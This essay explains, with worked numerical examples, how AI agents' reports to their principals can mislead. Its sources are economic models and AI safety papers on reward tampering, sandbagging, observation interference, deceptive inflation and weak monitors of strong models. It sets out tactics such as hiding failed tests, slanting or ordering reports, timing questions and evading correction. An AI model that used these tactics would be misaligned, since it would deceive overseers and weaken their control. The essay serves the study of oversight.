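Many reports contain no test that the principal can inspect, so the agent can see the facts and then say whatever it likes. Economists call this cheap talk. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an informed party whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will report, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

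Suppose a repair needs some fraction of a five-day week, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the agent knows the fraction. The principal wants to allow exactly the time needed, while the agent wants an extra 0.1 of a week, or half a day. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the time the principal allows and the time that party wants.

If she believed exact figures, the agent would always add half a day. She knows this and would subtract it, so the agent would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. She can still rely on a coarse report, in which the agent says "small job" if the repair needs less than a day and a half and "big job" if it needs more. She responds with the average for each range, which is three-quarters of a day for a small job and three and a quarter days for a big one.

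The split has to come at a day and a half, or 0.3 of the week. When the repair needs exactly that long, the agent would like two days. Both of her responses are one and a quarter days away from two, so the agent is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "small" for a shorter job and "big" for a longer one, so in both cases it prefers the true message.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for this case. If the agent's bias is b, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, two ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7 fill the week. Three ranges would need lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to at least 1.2, more than the whole week. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges won't fit, and the agent can't tell her anything useful.

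The vagueness hurts the agent too. Its average loss is about four times what it would be if she could see for herself how long the repair would take. She gains nothing by pressing it for a more exact figure, because she would have no reason to believe the extra precision.

### What silence means

Suppose the agent can't forge a test log but can decline to show one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Their argument implies that the agent should gain nothing by withholding the log.

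Suppose an agent has run ten tests and wants the principal to think as well of the build as possible. If all ten passed, it will show her the log, so if it shows her nothing, she can infer that at most nine passed. An agent with nine passes then has a reason to show its log too, because otherwise she will group its build with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to eight passes, then seven, and so on down. Only an agent with no passes has nothing to gain from showing the log, so she should take silence to mean that no tests passed.

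A principal who reasons like this can avoid being misled by the agent that hid its retries. When it reports one pass, she asks for the full log and treats a refusal as proof that the build failed at least once.

The argument fails if the principal doesn't know whether the agent has any evidence to withhold. Suppose that 70% of builds are sound, and that the agent can run a conclusive test on only half of them. It reports only passes, so it is silent about the 50% of builds it couldn't test and the 15% that failed. The principal can't tell these two groups apart, and 54% of the builds in them are sound (35 out of 65). Even if she reasons perfectly, she will therefore continue when she hears nothing, and the failed builds will get through.

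She also has to know which decision the agent prefers. If it might prefer either "continue" or "repair", she can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or good. Reports have to be short, and a paragraph about ten hours of work leaves out nearly everything. So she can infer very little from a missing result, and if she treated every gap as bad news, she would stop every job.

Real reports also mix claims the reader can check with claims she can't. *Verification Required* (2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which language models send each other messages that combine the two. In one of its examples, the sender cites a lab test to support a diagnosis but leaves out risk factors to tell a stronger story about the symptoms. The checkable part is accurate and lends credibility to the rest.

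*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks Bayesian persuasion as the most trustworthy of these ways of communicating, followed by verifiable disclosure and then cheap talk. The build example gives some reason to doubt that Bayesian persuasion belongs at the top. A principal who saw all three test results was right 96% of the time, while one whose agent had committed to a known rule did no better than if she had ignored the agent. How much commitment helps the principal depends on the rule, and in this example the agent wrote it.

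### Who really decides?

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. They argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are good. Some are so bad that neither person would pick a project without knowing more. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite. She approves it as long as their interests are close enough that his favourite is, on average, better for her than doing nothing.

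If the subordinate is an AI agent that learns enough to judge for itself 90% of the time, and the principal does so 20% of the time, the agent's preferred option goes ahead in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The principal approves it each time and could have refused, so the records would show her making all the decisions.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who investigates more regains real authority, but the subordinate then has less reason to look for good projects. It isn't clear that an AI agent would put in less effort for the same reason. If it doesn't, the boss can check its proposals more often and lose only her own time.

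### Options, order, timing and questions

An agent with real authority can steer a decision without recommending anything, by choosing which options to describe. Suppose the principal's preferences, from best to worst, are a one-day repair, a full audit, shipping now and a complete rewrite. If the agent offers her only the audit and shipping now, she chooses the audit. If it offers only shipping now and the rewrite, she ships. By accurately describing just two options, the agent can get her to choose anything except the one she likes least. Treating silence as bad news would help her only if she already had the missing option in mind.

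The order of a report can affect a decision because few people read the whole report. If a list of forty test results includes one failure and the principal reads only the first ten, she has a one in four chance of seeing the failure when the order is random, but no chance when the agent puts it last, even though the list is complete.

An agent can steer a decision by choosing when to ask, even if the principal knows everything the agent knows. So far she has needed to be 50% sure to continue, because the two possible mistakes were equally bad. Suppose the company announces the launch on Wednesday, which makes a needless delay three times as bad as before. She then needs to be only 25% sure. If she is 30% sure, she would stop on Tuesday but continue on Thursday, so an agent that wants to continue can wait until Thursday to ask.

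A question can steer a decision without making any claim. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I work on the start-up time next, or the documentation?" when something more urgent needs repair. If the principal assumes that the agent would have raised anything more urgent, she will choose between the two minor jobs instead of asking for the repair. Her assumption may be reasonable if the agent usually asks about the biggest problem. A message like "I'll deploy at five unless you object" goes further, because the agent will take silence as permission even if the principal hasn't read the message.

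### Models made for AI agents

The older models usually assume that the principal knows what the agent wants. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the principal knows neither the agent's aims nor its abilities. She sets rules in advance that link what the agent reports about itself to the actions she will recommend, reward or prohibit. The agent then reports, learns more and acts.

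These rules have to make it worthwhile for an agent to be both honest and obedient. An agent might pretend to be less capable than it is, receive the treatment intended for a weaker system, and then do something dangerous that a weaker system could not have done. Rules that deter dishonesty alone and disobedience alone might not prevent an agent from combining them.

The model also assumes that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but can't pass a test that is beyond it. This fits AI agents well, and researchers call such deliberate failure sandbagging. An agent's test results are therefore like the log that it could withhold but not forge. Bergemann and colleagues find that the value of testing depends on how ability and bias are related. If more capable agents are less biased, the principal can do as well as if she could see their ability and bias directly. She wants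 to give capable agents more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. If more capable agents are more biased, she would want to restrict them, so they would pretend to be weak. Asking agents about their ability is then useless, and the best she can do is offer them all the same permissions.

They also analyse a weak AI that monitors a stronger one. The monitor can see how biased the strong agent is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but the monitor may be biased too. As in the cheap-talk model, losses are squared distances. Suppose the strong agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1 in the same direction. If the monitor can only approve or block, it approves, because the strong agent's choices are fairly close to its own preferences. The human loses 0.09 on average and would have lost slightly less, 0.083, if the monitor had blocked the agent and imposed a fixed action.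 If the monitor can instead set the strong agent's rewards, it replaces the agent's bias with its own, so the human loses only 0.01. But when the strong agent is unbiased, the human loses nothing if the monitor simply approves, and still loses 0.01 if the monitor sets the rewards. How much power the monitor should have therefore depends on which system the human has more reason to distrust.

Bergemann and colleagues then construct a set of reward schedules that removes the monitor's influence. If the monitor misstates the strong agent's bias, that agent will sometimes take an extreme action, which harms the monitor more than the lie helps it. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. In the model, however, the monitor reads the strong agent's bias exactly. An honest misreading would select the wrong schedule just as a lie would, so the extreme action would sometimes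 occur.

A principal who checks an agent's reports against facts she already has can still miss a harmful lie. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who knows that 40% of patients need a treatment. She gives an AI a new attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. Unlike the agents in the earlier examples, the AI lies, reporting that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and none of the smaller group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the total she knows, and she treats the whole larger group and none of the people who need it.

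Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many decisions the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI is given only an attribute that singles out 1% of all patients, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. The remedy works less well when the doctor starts out less certain. If half the patients need treatment, the AI can get her to treat either the 1% or the other 99%. A related result by Dworczak and Smolin, summarised in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), limits the size of the influence. The person relying on the AI does best to accept its reports within a "trust region" and cut back any more extreme ones.

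In a reporting loop, an agent's report today also affects the terms on which it reports tomorrow. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the static model of Bergemann and colleagues to cover this. In this model, the agent's private characteristics can change over time, and the evidence the principal has today can determine which permissions she grants next. Future permissions therefore work as rewards and penalties for present reports.

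Tian finds that better monitoring widens the principal's options, but disclosing everything it reveals may not be best for her. How she uses evidence changes what the agent does. For example, if she withdraws write access after every reported failure, the agent has a reason to run fewer tests. Tian also has a result on how quickly to widen an agent's permissions. The agent's initial private knowledge can matter less over time, so the restrictions it required can relax, but restrictions against actions the principal can't observe may have to stay. The best schedule may therefore tighten at some points, even for an agent that has done nothing wrong.

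### Where the economics fits badly

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's reports are better described as cheap talk or as Bayesian persuasion. Hasani Balyani and colleagues favour cheap talk, because a model speaks after it has seen the facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) favours Bayesian persuasion, arguing that training on human ratings shapes a model's statements to win approval, much as the prosecutor shapes his investigation.

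Training fixes a model's reporting habits before any particular case comes up, which is a kind of commitment. But Bayesian persuasion also needs a principal who knows those habits. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the field, describes its decision makers as people who understand how the information is generated. Someone using a new model doesn't understand this, so she is closer to the naive principal who assumes there was one test. Her advantage over an employer with a new employee is that many people use the same model, and they could work out its habits by checking enough of its reports against the facts and sharing what they found.

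The models also assume different rewards from those available in practice. In some of the arrangements that Bergemann and colleagues study, the designer can make rewards as large as she likes at no cost. That is a fair description of training, where a reward is just a number, but not of a developer using a trained model, who can offer it little besides wider or narrower permissions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

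In one respect, AI agents are easier to manage than people. A principal can run many copies of an AI or reset its memory, so that it can't tell a test from the real task. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how this helps when an agent might behave well only to pass its tests, which would be worthless if it knew when it was being tested. A misaligned agent that can't tell the difference has to misbehave at the same rate in tests as in the real task. If that rate is 10%, it will pass ten tests in a row only 35% of the time. The paper shows that enough tests can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly, even when the agent has some clues about which situation it is in.

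All these models represent the agent as pursuing an aim. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's "preferences" may be only a compact description of consistent behaviour, and that selection could produce strategic-looking behaviour without any understanding. If developers retrain a system whenever they catch it misreporting, only the misreporting they miss will survive. The models could then predict an agent's reports fairly well even if the agent had never considered their effect on anyone.

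Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested how well the cheap-talk theory predicts what language models do. They gave eight models a number between 0 and 1, told them how the listener's response would determine their payoff, and asked them to send a message. With a bias of 0.12, the theory allows at most two ranges. But the models were rarely vague, and usually stated the number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. They behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximise their payoff or to be honest. When told how many ranges the theory allowed, the reasoning models named a correct range in between 20% and 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the others almost never did.

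The listener in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned each model's bias and subtracted it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A principal who takes numbers at face value wouldn't make that correction. If the true figure is 0.50 and the model reports 0.62, she acts on 0.62, which gives the model its highest possible payoff, so it would have no need to be vague.

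## How does a slanted report differ from tampering with what the principal observes?

An agent that wants its principal to think a build is sound can write her a slanted report, or it can edit the test log so that she sees passes where there were failures. She ends up with the same mistaken belief either way, but most people would use the word "tampering" only for editing the log. The theory of tampering comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get a high score, called its reward. Such an agent may learn to raise its score by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the task.

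### Three ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, so a program scores the agent by the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent could interfere with the program, with the people who train or correct it, or with the information it receives. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls these wireheading, feedback tampering and input tampering. Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a way of changing the program, since people's feedback determines which program the agent ends up with.

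In one version of the grid, the program at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user standing on one square corrects the program if the agent visits her. Two other squares switch whether rocks and diamonds count for or against the agent. The agent scores highest if it makes both count in its favour and brings as many as it can to the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the program would give it 3 points, while the intended rule would give it −1. An agent that plans to protect its present goal instead leaves the switches alone, walks around the user so that she never corrects the program, and goes on collecting rocks.

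In another version, the program has the right rule but receives its view of the grid only through the agent's camera, which shows four squares. The program counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures to the lens. The grid contains only one real diamond, so the agent scores best by putting fake diamonds in all four squares of the view and then walking to the goal area.

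The agent can therefore raise its reward along two causal paths:

action → position of the diamonds → camera image → reward

action → relation between the grid and the image → camera image → reward

An agent that works honestly changes the image by moving the diamonds. An agent that tapes a picture to the lens leaves the diamonds where they are and changes how the image depends on them. The existence of this second causal path shows only that the agent may have an incentive to tamper in this way. Without the path, it would have no such incentive.

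Some changes in the relation between the world and what is observed are harmless, such as those that happen when the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues call a change tampering only if it takes the relation outside the range that the designers intended. For a camera meant to show how many diamonds are in a goal area, the relation that matters is between the image and the number of diamonds. Taping a picture in front of the camera breaks that relation, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. A selective report has the same fault, because what it says is accurate but doesn't show the principal what they need to know.

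### Where a report fits

A principal who relies on an agent's report observes the work only through what the agent writes. The agent can therefore mislead her without altering any instrument or file.

This makes it harder to say what the intended range is. An engineer can check whether a camera still works normally, but the words of a report have only the meaning that the principal gives them. In the earlier example of hidden retries, nothing was wrong with the test or the log. The agent had changed what "passed" indicated about the state of the build, and the principal didn't know.

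| Method | In the grid | With the build |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | The agent makes rocks count in its favour | It edits the script that grades its work |
| Feedback tampering | It walks around the user who would correct the program | It keeps a problem from the manager who would change its task |
| Input tampering | It tapes pictures of diamonds to the lens | It replaces failures in the test log with passes |
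| Slanted report | No equivalent | It leaves the log alone and mentions only the run that passed |

A slanted report resembles input tampering because it gives the principal a wrong picture of the state, but input tampering can also obscure the agent's own view, which can discourage it. In the grid, the agent and the scoring program share one camera, so an agent that covers the lens with pictures can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function have separate observations. A principal and her agent usually have separate observations too. The agent reads the full log and she reads its summary, so it can distort her view without losing any of its own.

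The report resembles feedback tampering in how it affects her next instruction. That instruction sets what will count as success in the next round, much as the user's correction sets what the program will reward. An agent that doesn't mention a failed test is like the agent that walks around the user, because both avoid a correction that would have changed their task. One false report of "sound" can do both kinds of damage, since it makes the finished job look good and gets the agent a "continue".

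The usual protections against tampering also work less well against a slanted report. An engineer can deny the agent write access to the test log, or keep a copy where the agent can't reach it, but she can't deny it write access to its own report. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to stop a sufficiently capable agent even where engineers can use them, and they look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper. With a slanted report, though, the principal can still find the truth by checking the log, if the agent has left it alone.

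### A helper that hides things

The agents described so far misled people to serve their own aims or to get a higher score. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that wanted exactly what its user wants would ever hide anything from her. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an assistant with the same reward function. Only the person knows that function, so the assistant has to learn her preferences from what she does. Earlier analyses assumed that both could see the whole state of the world. In a partially observable assistance game, each sees only part of it, and the assistant's actions can affect what she sees.

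Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant's action interferes with the principal's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the principal a strictly more informative signal. They take their definition of "more informative" from statistics. One signal is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state, possibly using a random draw, but could not produce the first from the second in the same way.

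Suppose the agent can show its principal either the results of all three test runs or a single line saying whether any run passed. She could write that line herself from the full results, but couldn't recover the results from it. If both displays take the same time and resources and have no other effects, showing only the line is interference. If printing all the results would delay the build, the definition doesn't apply, because the agent then has to weigh her information against something else she wants.

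Interference doesn't have to give her false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs whatever it hides. Her beliefs are calibrated if, for example, 35% of the builds she considers 35% likely to be sound are sound. The proof treats the assistant as part of her surroundings. If she knows its policy, she knows how likely it is to take each action in each situation, just as she might know how often a thermometer sticks. She can then add the assistant's observations and actions to her description of the world and apply Bayes' rule, treating the hiding of information as another event whose probability she knows.

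Her beliefs also stay calibrated if she is unsure of the policy, as long as her probabilities for the possible policies are calibrated. Because of this result, Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception". But someone can be calibrated without learning anything. In the example where 30% of builds are sound, someone who says "30%" about every build is perfectly calibrated. The naive principal who didn't know about the retries wasn't even calibrated, because she was 52% sure of builds that were sound 35% of the time.

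An assistant that shares a person's goal often has good reason to let her observe more. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. She can then run an experiment or do nothing. The experiment is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will show her when it fails. More generally, an assistant that has no information she lacks never needs to interfere with what she observes, provided she responds to the assistant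 as well as possible.

### Passing on what it knows

An assistant that knows more than the user may need to hide something to help her. Suppose she asks for a list of the ten CUDA versions that shows which are available to install. The assistant also knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can communicate only by removing items from the list. If six are available and two of those are compatible, she has a one in three chance of choosing a compatible version when she picks at random from the available ones. If the assistant hides the four that are available but incompatible, any available version she picks will work.

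Each removal counts as interference, because she could have crossed the item off herself. Yet if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because it shows her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if she would have learned more under another policy with the same effects, given that she knows which policy the assistant follows. They prove that an assistant and a person who cooperate as well as possible never need this kind of interference.

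The definition for policies measures information, not honesty. An agent that always reported "unsound" for a sound build and "sound" for an unsound one wouldn't be interfering under it, because a principal who knew the agent's habit could reverse every report, although a naive principal would get every build wrong.

If the assistant can send her messages, it no longer needs to edit the list, because it can show her all six versions and say which two will work. In the proof, the assistant passes on everything it observes, and she does the filtering it would otherwise have done for her. The theorem assumes that reading takes her no time and that she never misunderstands, and Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when the assistant can send text. Language-model agents can always send text, so they have less excuse for hiding things than the assistant in the example.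 But their reports still have to be short, and an agent that mentions only the two compatible versions may be saving her time.

### Finding out what she wants

In the next example, a person is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its processor comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and it will later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

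Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines. If she sees them as they are, she will choose by brand, and the assistant will not learn whether she prefers CPU or GPU machines. If the assistant makes one of them look like a GPU machine, her choice will show which type she prefers. The right brand now is worth 1 to her, and the right type later is worth 10. If she is equally likely to prefer either brand and either type, the pretence lowers her average payoff by 0.5 now, because she gets a brand at random, and raises it by 5 later, because the assistant no longer has to guess which type she prefers.

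This assistant shows her a false choice, which is worse than leaving something out. It does so because its reward function doesn't penalize misleading her. If she objected to being misled, as Christiano expects people to, an assistant that shared all her values would have to count her objection as a reason not to mislead her.

She could make the pretence unnecessary by using her choice as a code, such as taking the left-hand machine whenever she prefers GPUs, but few people would think of this or give up their preferred brand to do it. The assistant would do better to simply ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the two can send each other messages, there is a best way to cooperate in which the assistant never interferes and the person takes what she sees at face value. They add that asking is reasonable for one decision but becomes a burden when the assistant has many to make.

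### Sparing her a harder choice

An assistant may also withhold information because people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option.

She has to run a command with one of two flags (settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can give her the full manual page, which shows which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary that shows only which is better. With the summary, she compares an average value of 4 with 0. When β is 1, she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better flag is worth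 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and she gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does better to give her the summary, even though neither has private information.

The difference is less than 2%, and it depends on how the model represents error. Emmons and colleagues attribute it to the manual being longer and easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. She does worse with the manual only because, in the model, people are careless when little is at stake. If she were much more erratic, with a β of 0.1, the result would reverse, and she would get about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary. The paper leaves testing its claims on real people to later work.

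### How much should it hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding a product conveys some of the assistant's knowledge to the person but destroys some of her own. There are five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for each product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the person then picks from the rest, usually favouring the ones that look best to her. The assistant does best by hiding the products for which its own number is lowest, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

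The experiment ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant could see two of its five numbers and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products did more harm than good. An assistant with no private numbers did worse with each product it hid, while one that knew more had reason to hide more.

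The sizes of these effects are easy to calculate for a person who always picks the best-looking of the remaining products. The table gives the average value of what she gets.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees none of its numbers | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A fully informed assistant can thus add about 0.08 by hiding two or three products. If it instead told her all five of its numbers, she could add them to her own and would average 1.48. Hiding products helps her much less than telling her the numbers, but it is better than nothing if the assistant can't communicate with her.

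### When training rewards appearances

An agent may also hide things because training has taught it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes the system more likely to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those people see only part of what the system did.

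In their model, the person looks at what is visible, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Training therefore favours the policy that looks best to her. Write J for the true average value of a policy's work, and J_obs for its average value as she judges it. She overestimates some pieces of work and underestimates others. If O is her average overestimate and U her average underestimate, then

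J_obs = J + O − U

Suppose training settles on a policy that looks better to her than the best policy but is really worse. Then J_obs is higher and J is lower than under the best policy, so O − U must be higher. This means she overestimates the work more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent has given up real value to make its good work visible. Their theorem that at least one must happen assumes that what she sees depends only on the state, with no randomness, and that training has unlimited data.

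Overjustification leaves the principal better informed, but a report that is too thorough can use up the attention she needs for her next instruction. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and leave the rest for planning. If the student spends the full hour explaining, the adviser learns more about last week's work but has no time to discuss what comes next.

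How the principal interprets a gap in the log can affect whether the agent learns to hide errors or to report too much. In one example, an agent tries to install CUDA and can hide any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the principal thinks that the agent either hid a failure or never tried. If she isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns in training to hide errors. In another example, an agent installs the NumPy package, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. If she suspects that the agent skipped the job when the log shows nothing, it learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. So a principal who treats every gap as bad news, as the economic argument about disclosure recommends, may get longer reports than she wants.

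Simulated agents learned to hide errors exactly where the theory predicted, and matched its predictions about long logs in all but four settings. Lang and colleagues also adapted the training to account for what the person could and couldn't see. In four test settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the adapted training found it in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, even a perfect model of the person's beliefs left her preferences ambiguous, because her choices couldn't show how she felt about things she couldn't see.

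The two CUDA installers behave differently because people score them differently. The assistant that switches on logging scores well only if the experiment works, so it benefits when the person knows about a failure. The agent trained on her feedback scores well if the installation looks successful, and a visible error lowers its score.

The theorem about deceptive inflation doesn't cover reports directly. Lang and colleagues assume that what people see depends on the state of the world and not on what the agent tells them. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing, but they exclude such cases. The model of Emmons and colleagues, published a year later, lets the assistant's actions determine what the person sees, so it can include a report, but it assumes that the assistant shares the person's goal. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments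 by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that training on people's feedback can teach language models to mislead them.

### Does withholding show bad intent?

A principal who finds that her agent left something out can't conclude from this alone that it meant to steer her. The agent may have removed options that wouldn't work, or shortened a page that it expected her to misread. It may also have left out a failure because it was trained to look good.

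Giving the agent an easy way to explain itself would help separate these cases. An assistant that hid four CUDA versions because it couldn't tell the user they were incompatible would no longer need to hide them, while an agent that hid an error to look successful would still have a reason to. The check isn't conclusive, because an assistant that wants to spare the user a difficult choice would also keep its summary short. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold something and let users override the decision.

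How much a naive principal suffers depends on the agent's aims and on whether the agent is right. If she takes the shortened list of CUDA versions at face value, she wrongly believes that only two versions are available, but she installs one that works. If she trusts an empty error log, she may run an experiment on software that isn't installed. The helpful assistant can also harm her by mistake, for example if it removes the only version that would have worked because it thinks that version is incompatible. If the assistant had left that version on the list and explained why it rejected it, she might have noticed the mistake.

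## Is the loop a case of auto-induced distributional shift?

An agent that affects its principal's next instruction changes its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. ADS occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs, which is how often each kind of input arrives.

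Krueger and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends news articles and is judged by how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its accuracy rises if it learns more about its users, but also if the users who are hard to predict leave. They call the second way a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it. Yudkowsky's instruction-following agent can likewise improve its results by doing better work or by getting easier instructions.

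A system doesn't cause every shift in the data it sees. For example, a crash predictor trained on summer data will do badly when it snows. Other shifts are the purpose of the system. A good collision warning makes the driver brake, which prevents the predicted collision and changes the crash data. This shift is desirable because the designers wanted fewer collisions. Similarly, an agent that reports a failed test, and is therefore told to repair the build, has shifted its instructions in a way its principal wants.

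### Different jobs or different answers

Krueger and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive, from concept shift, a change in what follows from the same input. A news service that runs inflammatory stories may cause covariate shift by attracting people with extreme views and driving off moderates. Concept shift occurs if reading a false story makes the same person more inclined to click on similar ones.

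An agent's reports can change both the jobs it receives and how its principal responds to the same situation. If the agent keeps describing database work as slow and risky, its principal may stop asking for it, which is a covariate shift. If the agent keeps describing failed tests as noise, she may start saying "continue" after failures that would once have made her stop. Covariate shift can also occur across many principals, if those who distrust an agent's cheerful reports move to another product and those who believe them stay.

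*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations in reinforcement learning terms. The conversation so far is the state, the model's reply is the action, and the user's response is part of the "dynamics", which determine how one state leads to the next. A reply that changes the user's next request therefore affects the environment in an ordinary way, much as a robot does when it moves a box. Reinforcement learning normally encourages agents to affect their environment when doing so increases their reward. Whether an agent learns to use its reports to change later requests depends on which of the reports' effects its training rewards.

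### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would show that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

A model would score higher on its final test if it memorised the answers. That incentive is always present, but designers hide it by keeping the test out of the training data. Similarly, the recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, but a training method that rewards only the current prediction hides it, because the learner gets no reward for changing which users visit tomorrow. Even if the method revealed the incentive, the learner might never pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles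 make people leave.

In the build example, an agent gained 21 percentage points by always reporting "sound". That calculation shows only that an incentive exists. A developer also needs to know whether training would reveal it, and changing the training method can reveal it even if the scoring rule stays the same.

Hiding an incentive from an agent does not forbid the behaviour. An agent with no incentive to change its principal's mind may still change it by accident or by giving her a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer such an agent to one that tries to keep people's preferences as they are, since the latter would have a reason to withhold even good arguments.

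### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal an incentive. The tests are problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In both, the learner can give up some score now to make its next input more favourable, and it passes if it does not make this trade.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have an average of zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

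If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total loss of 2 per step. A learner can make its task easier by deliberately giving a wrong answer. If it always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its average loss is about 1.25 on that number and zero on the first.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. It gets these rewards:

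| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. The designers want a short-sighted agent that considers only the current reward, so the agent passes by defecting. In a reporting loop, cooperating would be like accepting a slightly worse score for a report to get a better instruction afterwards.

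Ordinary training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed the tests. The rewards were the same, and each learner still trained only on its current score, but population-based training compared learners after their earlier choices had improved their situation, and copied the ones that were doing well.

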